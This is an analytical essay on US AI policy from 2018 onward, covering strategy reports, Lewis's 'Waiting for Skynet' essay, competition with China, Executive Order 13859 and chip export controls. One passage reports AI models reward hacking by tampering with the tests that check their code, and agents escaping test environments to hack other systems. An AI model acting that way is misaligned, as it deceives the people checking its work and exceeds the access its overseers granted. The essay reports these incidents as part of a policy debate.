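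Congress has been moving toward human control. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganizing to use more autonomy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new command that would speed the services' adoption of drones and robots and begin operating by October 2027.

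### Civilian risks and who should set the rules

On civilian uses, the 2018 report said in a passage quoted by AIwire that "apocalyptic warnings" from some people in technology were "overblown", but that privacy, algorithmic bias, safety and control would all raise new problems. It called for the government to lead in developing standards for safety, ethics and control, and to work with companies on methods of testing and certification.

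For a system that reads X-rays, this might mean a standard that sets the highest acceptable rate of missed tumors, both overall and for each group of patients. An independent laboratory would test the system on images its developers had never seen, and hospitals would buy only certified products. The tests would need to include deliberate attacks. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who testified beside Carter in January 2018, gave the example of a luggage scanner that someone learns to trick to get a bomb through (House Armed Services Committee, *China’s Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies*, hearing record published 2019).

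The report's cases show that certification suits some risks much better than others. It fits medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where the authors warned that opaque systems would create "significant safety and legal risks". In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan has to give reasons, and it can't do that honestly if nobody knows how the system reached its answer.

Testing each system separately works less well for trading programs, which may pass their own tests and still help cause a crash when they interact. The useful safeguard is a rule for the whole market, like the automatic pause in trading. Testing is even less suited to election bots, because a model that writes convincing messages is working properly, and the harm comes from what its user does with it. The paper warned that such bots would become nearly indistinguishable from people, and language models have since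 made that forecast look accurate.

The DeepMind case had little to do with machine intelligence. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test a kidney-alert app that used a fixed formula instead of machine learning. The British regulator ruled against the trust under ordinary data protection law. The case supports the report's concern about public trust, but it is stronger evidence for enforcing privacy law than for new AI standards.

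The National Machine Intelligence Strategy called for governance to develop "in partnership with industry, not in opposition to it". Its best argument is that companies know how their systems work and where they fail, and officials who write a test without that knowledge will probably write a bad one. The objection is that companies will use the partnership to shape their own rules. They can argue for tests their products already pass, or for certification so expensive that only large firms can afford it. The risk of expensive certification should have worried Elliot, who also wanted to lower barriers for startups. The objection is stronger because a large contractor paid for the report.

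Partnership can still work if companies supply evidence and someone else decides. The government could publish what each company asked for and pay its own experts well enough that they can disagree with the companies. Without some such separation of roles, the public can't tell whose standard it got.

A prominent case in 2026 complicated the objection, because the company wanted stricter limits than the government did. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported that the June memorandum also stops vendors from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model from military use, even over safety concerns. The 2018 proposal for government-led standards works less well for military AI, because the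 government is both customer and regulator and may want weaker rules than its suppliers do.

### "Waiting for Skynet"

The program said little about catastrophic risk beyond calling it "overblown". At the January 2018 hearing, Representative James Langevin mentioned Elon Musk's warning that AI was the biggest existential threat to mankind and asked how to ensure that countries developed it responsibly. None of the three witnesses addressed the warning. Carter, who answered last, talked about American companies' foreign users and the value of allies. Langevin had asked several questions at once, so the witnesses' silence on the warning is weak evidence of their views on it.

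The title of Lewis's CSIS essay *Waiting for Skynet* refers to the computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and turns its weapons on people. Lewis accepted that machines would eventually think, but gave three reasons why this was not cause for alarm.

Lewis began with past fears about automation. In 1964 a group of scientists warned President Johnson that computers and automation would destroy jobs and spread poverty, but the next fifty years of automation did not make Americans poorer. Offices full of people with adding machines disappeared, and those people found other work.

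This is decent but limited evidence about jobs. The people with adding machines could move to work that computers couldn't do, but a machine that can do nearly everything leaves less work to move to. It is very weak evidence about losing control. An adding machine can't form a plan or hide a mistake, so its record of staying under control is almost no evidence about a machine that can. Lewis partly conceded this when he wrote that the past "doesn't always predict the future".

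His second reason was that "algorithms are written by humans", so humans decide what algorithms do. This was true of most software in 1964, but it's misleading about machine learning. Engineers write the procedure for training a model, choose the data and decide what to reward. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody wrote those numbers, and nobody can simply read them. Engineers influence the result, often strongly, but they have to test the model to find out what it does.

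Recent tests have found AI models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. One well-known example is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Coding models, for instance, have tampered with the tests that check their work instead of fixing the program. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

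People still decide whether to train such systems and where to use them, as Lewis could answer, and these incidents are far from Skynet. But his argument also needed people to control what a system does once it is switched on. His phrase "with the right design" assumes that engineers know how to produce that design, and this is mainly what the worried scientists doubt.

Finally, Lewis wrote that those who think AI is different "admit that their fears won't be realized for decades". Many of them did expect a long wait in 2018, but some prominent forecasters no longer do, and Lewis's description no longer fits the worried side. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. The group has long expected fast progress, however, and very capable AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

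The premise was a poor reason for complacency even when people believed it. Carter was then asking Congress to fund research that might take 20 to 30 years to produce results. If benefits that far off justified spending public money on building AI in 2018, dangers equally far off justified spending some on learning how to control it.

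## Competition with China and the 2019 executive order

A government that wants its country to lead in AI can build up its own research and industry, or it can try to deny a rival what it needs. These aims often conflict. A Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory adds to American research, but a policy of denying knowledge to China would treat her as a way for knowledge to reach China. In his January 2018 testimony, Carter mostly favored building up American research and industry. He wrote that if China wanted to send its best students to American universities and put billions of dollars into American startups, "so much the better for us".

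### Chinese students and investment

Carter was responding to a February 2017 report from DIUx, the Pentagon unit that brings in commercial technology. Brown and Singh, who wrote the report, updated it in the month he testified. The update, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), estimated that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of venture deals, the private funding rounds that pay for young companies, between 2015 and 2017. This worried Brown and Singh because startups were developing much of the technology that future weapons would use, and an investor could learn about it as early as the Pentagon did. The Pentagon might also be unable to buy from a startup that had taken Chinese money.

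The government's main tool for stopping such deals was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). It could review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control, so it could not review a minority stake in a startup. Brown and Singh saw these investments as a small part of a decades-long effort that also included espionage, cyber theft and the recruitment of scientists.

Carter doubted that restricting investment would work. He argued that investors can disguise the source of their money more easily than officials can trace it, and that China would still have other ways to get technology. Blocked investors might turn to theft or put their money into Chinese startups instead. He also thought nobody could draw up a sensible list of technologies to protect, since even Fitbits and the song-recognition app Shazam had some theoretical military use.

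His point about theft is the weakest of these. Brown and Singh described Chinese theft on a huge scale at a time when Chinese investors faced few restrictions, so open investment evidently hadn't replaced theft. He also wanted CFIUS to cover joint ventures and non-controlling stakes, which would close the gap Brown and Singh complained about. That position is hard to reconcile with his doubts about tracing money, because investors who can hide their money from a ban can also hide it from a review.

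The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how often the government should block deals. Carter wanted it to block those that truly threatened strategic industries, allow the rest, and focus on punishing theft and opening the Chinese market to American companies. Someone would still have to decide which startups mattered to the military, although Carter had called predicting military uses "impractical, if not impossible".

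His argument about students was better supported. Brown and Singh inferred that a quarter of graduate students in American science and engineering programs were Chinese, and wrote that nearly all would take their knowledge home because they had no visas to stay. This was badly wrong for AI researchers. Carter and Crumpler later reported that, among Chinese-born authors at a leading AI conference who had attended American graduate schools, 78 percent had stayed in the United States to work. Researchers who publish at such a conference aren't typical graduates, but National Science Foundation surveys have also found that most Chinese citizens with American science and engineering doctorates are still in the country years later.

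A better argument for caution is that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to military needs, a university can pass on what a returning scientist knows. According to the South China Morning Post, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that American rules on sharing scientific knowledge rest on "potentially outdated assumptions". Even if most students stay, a few people can take a great deal of knowledge home. This concern supports restrictions on particular laboratories and projects much better than turning away Chinese students in general.

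### What Carter and Crumpler found in China

For their 2019 study, Carter and Crumpler collected public data on research, startups and the use of AI, and made four trips to China over 18 months. They interviewed engineers, investors, academics, officials and company leaders there, as well as Western executives who competed with Chinese firms. The interviews helped check the statistics, because Chinese experts tend to embellish the country's achievements and foreign competitors tend to dismiss them. Chinese facial recognition companies, for example, all promoted their technical leadership, but many privately discounted their Chinese competitors' claims.

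Readers can't check the interviews, however, because Carter and Crumpler identified the people they met only by type and didn't say how many there were. Some of the study's corporate sponsors also had commercial reasons to prefer the open relationship with China that it recommended.

It cites figures from the 2018 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning research conference. Twenty-five percent of authors with accepted papers were born in China. Less than a third of them worked or studied there, while 60 percent were at American companies or universities. Chinese-born researchers in the United States therefore made up about 15 percent of all authors, nearly twice the share of Chinese-born researchers in China.

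China had been trying since 2008 to attract such people through its Thousand Talents Program. Carter and Crumpler thought the program appealed mostly to mid-tier researchers, because the best could already get funding abroad, along with cleaner air, better schools for their children and more intellectual freedom. They suggested that the Trump administration's visa restrictions might do more to keep talent in China than Thousand Talents had. The figures are strong evidence that the United States had more to gain than to lose from Chinese researchers, although they come from one conference and can't establish where the whole profession lives.

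The evidence on fundamental research was more mixed than the conclusion that China "lags behind" suggests. A broad citation rating favored the United States by 465 to 236. But the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence accepted 265 papers by Chinese researchers and 268 by Americans, although the Chinese had submitted 30 percent more. The two countries were level in highly cited papers on deep learning that year. China looked much weaker in accumulated reputation than in recent work, as one would expect of a country that was catching up.

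China had a clearer weakness in the adoption of AI by ordinary industry. By one estimate, American industries were 3.7 times as digitized as Chinese ones. Forecasters expected American organizations to spend $295 billion on software in 2018, compared with $23 billion in China. A factory that keeps its maintenance records on paper has little data for training a machine learning system. Carter and Crumpler thought industrial uses, rather than chatbots and shopping apps, would account for most of AI's economic value.

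Carter and Crumpler nonetheless put the "smart money" on continued Chinese progress, and called Chinese leadership by 2030 "possible, if not a given". They advised Americans not to treat AI as zero-sum, a contest in which one country's gain is always the other's loss. This is good advice for research and trade, where a Chinese discovery can help an American company, but less so for weapons, because a military advantage exists only relative to someone else. They partly allowed for this by accepting limits on unique technologies with direct military uses.

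Lewis was more doubtful about China. He contributed a chapter to *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, a collection for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Other contributors feared that AI would let China offer the world a model of prosperity under tight political control. Lewis gave five reasons to doubt it:

- China relied on coercion and bribery for influence, and had alienated many of its neighbors.
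- The Communist Party was losing legitimacy at home as the revolution receded.
- More state control would slow innovation.
- AI would help a military only if it had the doctrine to use it well, and China had no clear lead there.
- AI surveillance worked in China because of powerful institutions of social control that few other countries had.

Lewis's argument about state control is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study. He described the Chinese approach as a version of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, with AI and some market tools added. Carter and Crumpler argued that China's AI plan was mostly a signal to private companies, and urged the United States to "take a page out of China's book". Both views can be partly right, because a government can guide companies lightly one year and interfere with them the next. But they lead to different forecasts, and Chinese AI has continued to progress,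 which so far favors Carter and Crumpler's.

Lewis and his colleagues largely agreed on policy. Lewis thought American neglect of research, education and immigration mattered more than Chinese acceleration, and he warned the United States not to cut itself off from foreign talent.

### The executive order

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, which was roughly what Carter and others had been hoping for. It established the "American AI Initiative" and assigned a committee of officials to coordinate it. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular but makes sense as an instruction to people preparing budgets.

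The table compares the order with the 2018 strategy report, using AIwire, Defense One and the extract in ThePrint as sources for the report. The order provided no new money for any of its measures.

| Area | 2018 strategy report | 2019 executive order | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Fund long-term work that companies neglect | Agencies treat AI as a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount | Same priority, but no sum and no special protection for long-term work |
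| Data and computing | Publish more government data, with privacy protection and quality standards | The same, plus priority for AI on government supercomputers and a study of cloud computing | Close match on data |
| Workforce | An initiative specifically for machine intelligence, with more computer science and programming | Priority for AI within existing fellowships and training, with preference for US citizens | Match on computer science; no new program |
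| Governance and standards | Government leads on safety, ethics and control, and develops testing and certification with industry | A federal plan for technical standards, and guidance to regulators that also seeks to reduce barriers to AI | Match on standards; no certification |
| Defense | Forecasts of algorithmic warfare and AI in command and control | The Pentagon shares computing and recruits specialists; a separate plan protects American technology | Little overlap |
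| International engagement | American companies' global reach as a source of influence | Work with allies, open foreign markets and keep critical technology from rivals | Partial match; more emphasis on protection |

The order's lack of funding was partly unavoidable, because only Congress can appropriate money. But the president could have named an amount to request from Congress. The order instead left each agency to decide what was "appropriate". In practice, an agency head who wanted to spend more on AI would have to take the money from something else.

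The order also sought both to build up American AI and to deny it to rivals. Trump directed his national security adviser to organize a plan, classified if necessary, to protect the American advantage in AI against "strategic competitors". The preference for citizens in fellowships reflects a similar aim, although governments also have ordinary reasons to spend their education budgets on their own citizens.

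Carter and Crumpler praised the order's "five pillars", listing them as research, infrastructure, workforce, international engagement and governance. Their list left out protection against rivals, which made the order look closer to their own agenda than it was. But seven months after the order was issued, they wrote, "little has been done to implement the executive order". They also said the administration was undermining it by cutting science and education budgets and restricting visas for skilled people.

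### What came of the order

The study's complaint about implementation came only a month after several of the order's deadlines had passed, and the administration had met one of the most important. In August 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its plan for federal work on AI standards, within the 180 days Trump had allowed. The guidance for regulators had the same deadline, but the White House budget office did not release a draft until January 2020 and published the final version that November, fifteen months late.

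Carter and Crumpler also exaggerated when they described budgets as slashed. The administration proposed deep cuts, but Congress mostly refused them, and the National Science Foundation's budget grew from about $7.5 billion in fiscal 2017 to about $8.3 billion in fiscal 2020. Still, the proposed cuts showed how little the order had changed the administration's priorities. The criticism of visa policy is better supported, since in 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that supported military-civil fusion.

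Congress then wrote federal coordination of AI research into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of a defense law that took effect on January 1, 2021, according to CounselStack. The act also authorized several billion dollars over five years, but Congress still had to appropriate the money separately.

The best independent test of Carter and Crumpler's verdict is *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022 by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford. They checked what agencies had done under the 2019 order, a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and a related law. They could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not published the required plans identifying their powers to regulate AI. Some agencies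 may have done the work without publishing it, so the true record was probably better. But nearly four years after the 2019 order, it was still poor enough to support the substance of Carter and Crumpler's verdict.

The 2019 order appears to still be in force. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump describes his January 2025 order as revoking his predecessor's policy, meaning President Biden's 2023 order. Most of the deadlines in the 2019 order passed long ago, so it now serves mainly as a standing instruction to agencies to give AI priority in research and education.

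### Did the 2018 report influence the order?

The resemblance in the table is weak evidence of influence, because many people were recommending the same things. The Obama administration's 2016 reports had already addressed many of the same topics. Defense One reported that officials from DARPA and other agencies called for research money, open data and better computer science education at House subcommittee hearings on AI in early 2018. Foreign governments were also setting an example. CSIS analysts counted 18 countries that had followed Canada's 2017 strategy with their own, though only nine had fully funded theirs.

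The order doesn't use the term "machine intelligence" or mention certification, and it includes almost nothing about the military uses that the report treated as transformative. These were among the report's more unusual ideas, so their presence would have been the best evidence that Trump's staff had borrowed from it. The order doesn't credit CSIS or Booz Allen either, but that tells us little because presidents rarely cite think tanks in executive orders.

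Carter and Crumpler's silence is slightly more informative. They discussed the order at length in 2019 but claimed no credit for it, though they had an obvious reason to mention their report if it had helped to shape the order. They traced China's 2017 plan to the Obama reports but made no similar claim about Trump's order. Drafts, emails or an account from someone who worked on the order could settle whether the report influenced it. Without them, the most likely explanation is that both drew on ideas already common in Washington.

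### Openness since 2019

Like Carter, Manuel (2019) resisted the turn toward denying China access to American technology, arguing that the United States should compete with China and sometimes collaborate with it "instead of closing the U.S. system". But in 2018 Congress had already passed one law extending CFIUS to some minority investments and another tightening export controls. Carter and Crumpler later described both as efforts to curtail Chinese progress, although Carter had told Congress that reforming CFIUS was "essential" and had specifically endorsed covering minority stakes. They complained more consistently that Congress had passed these laws but almost nothing to build up American AI.

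The argument for denial has since become more ambitious. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026) argues that strengthening American industry is "necessary, but not sufficient", and makes more than 100 recommendations for slowing China, including limits on its access to knowledge and finance. ITIF's *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) still calls for stronger investment screening. That could mean that officials have enforced the 2018 reform too weakly, or that Carter was right that money is hard to trace.

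The case for denial is strongest for advanced chips, which Carter's arguments don't address well. He pointed out that the military couldn't control quadcopters and phone apps, which anyone can make or buy. But only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on equipment from a few others. Lewis noted in 2018 that China still relied on foreign suppliers for such chips despite massive investment. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of these chips and the equipment to make them, and it has revised the rules several times since.

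CSIS's own analysis moved in the same direction. Gregory Allen, the first director of its AI center, has defended the chip controls while criticizing their enforcement. He reported in 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Carter had warned about this kind of disguise. But Huawei needed shell companies because the controls had blocked the easier route, and controls that make chips harder for a rival to get can be worth having even if some chips get through.

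Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders despite the controls. It is hard to know how much closer they would be with unlimited chips, so supporters and critics of the controls can both cite the result as evidence. Carter's warning that restrictions would push China to invest more at home looks right, since Beijing has made self-sufficiency in chips a national priority. But Beijing was already investing before the controls, through the chip fund he described to Congress.

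Carter's argument about people now needs updating. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. In 2018 the United States could reasonably expect to train and keep many of China's best AI researchers. China can now train many of them itself, which makes American universities less of an advantage than Carter supposed. It also weakens the case for turning Chinese students away, because the United States would lose those who would have stayed, and China can increasingly educate them at home.
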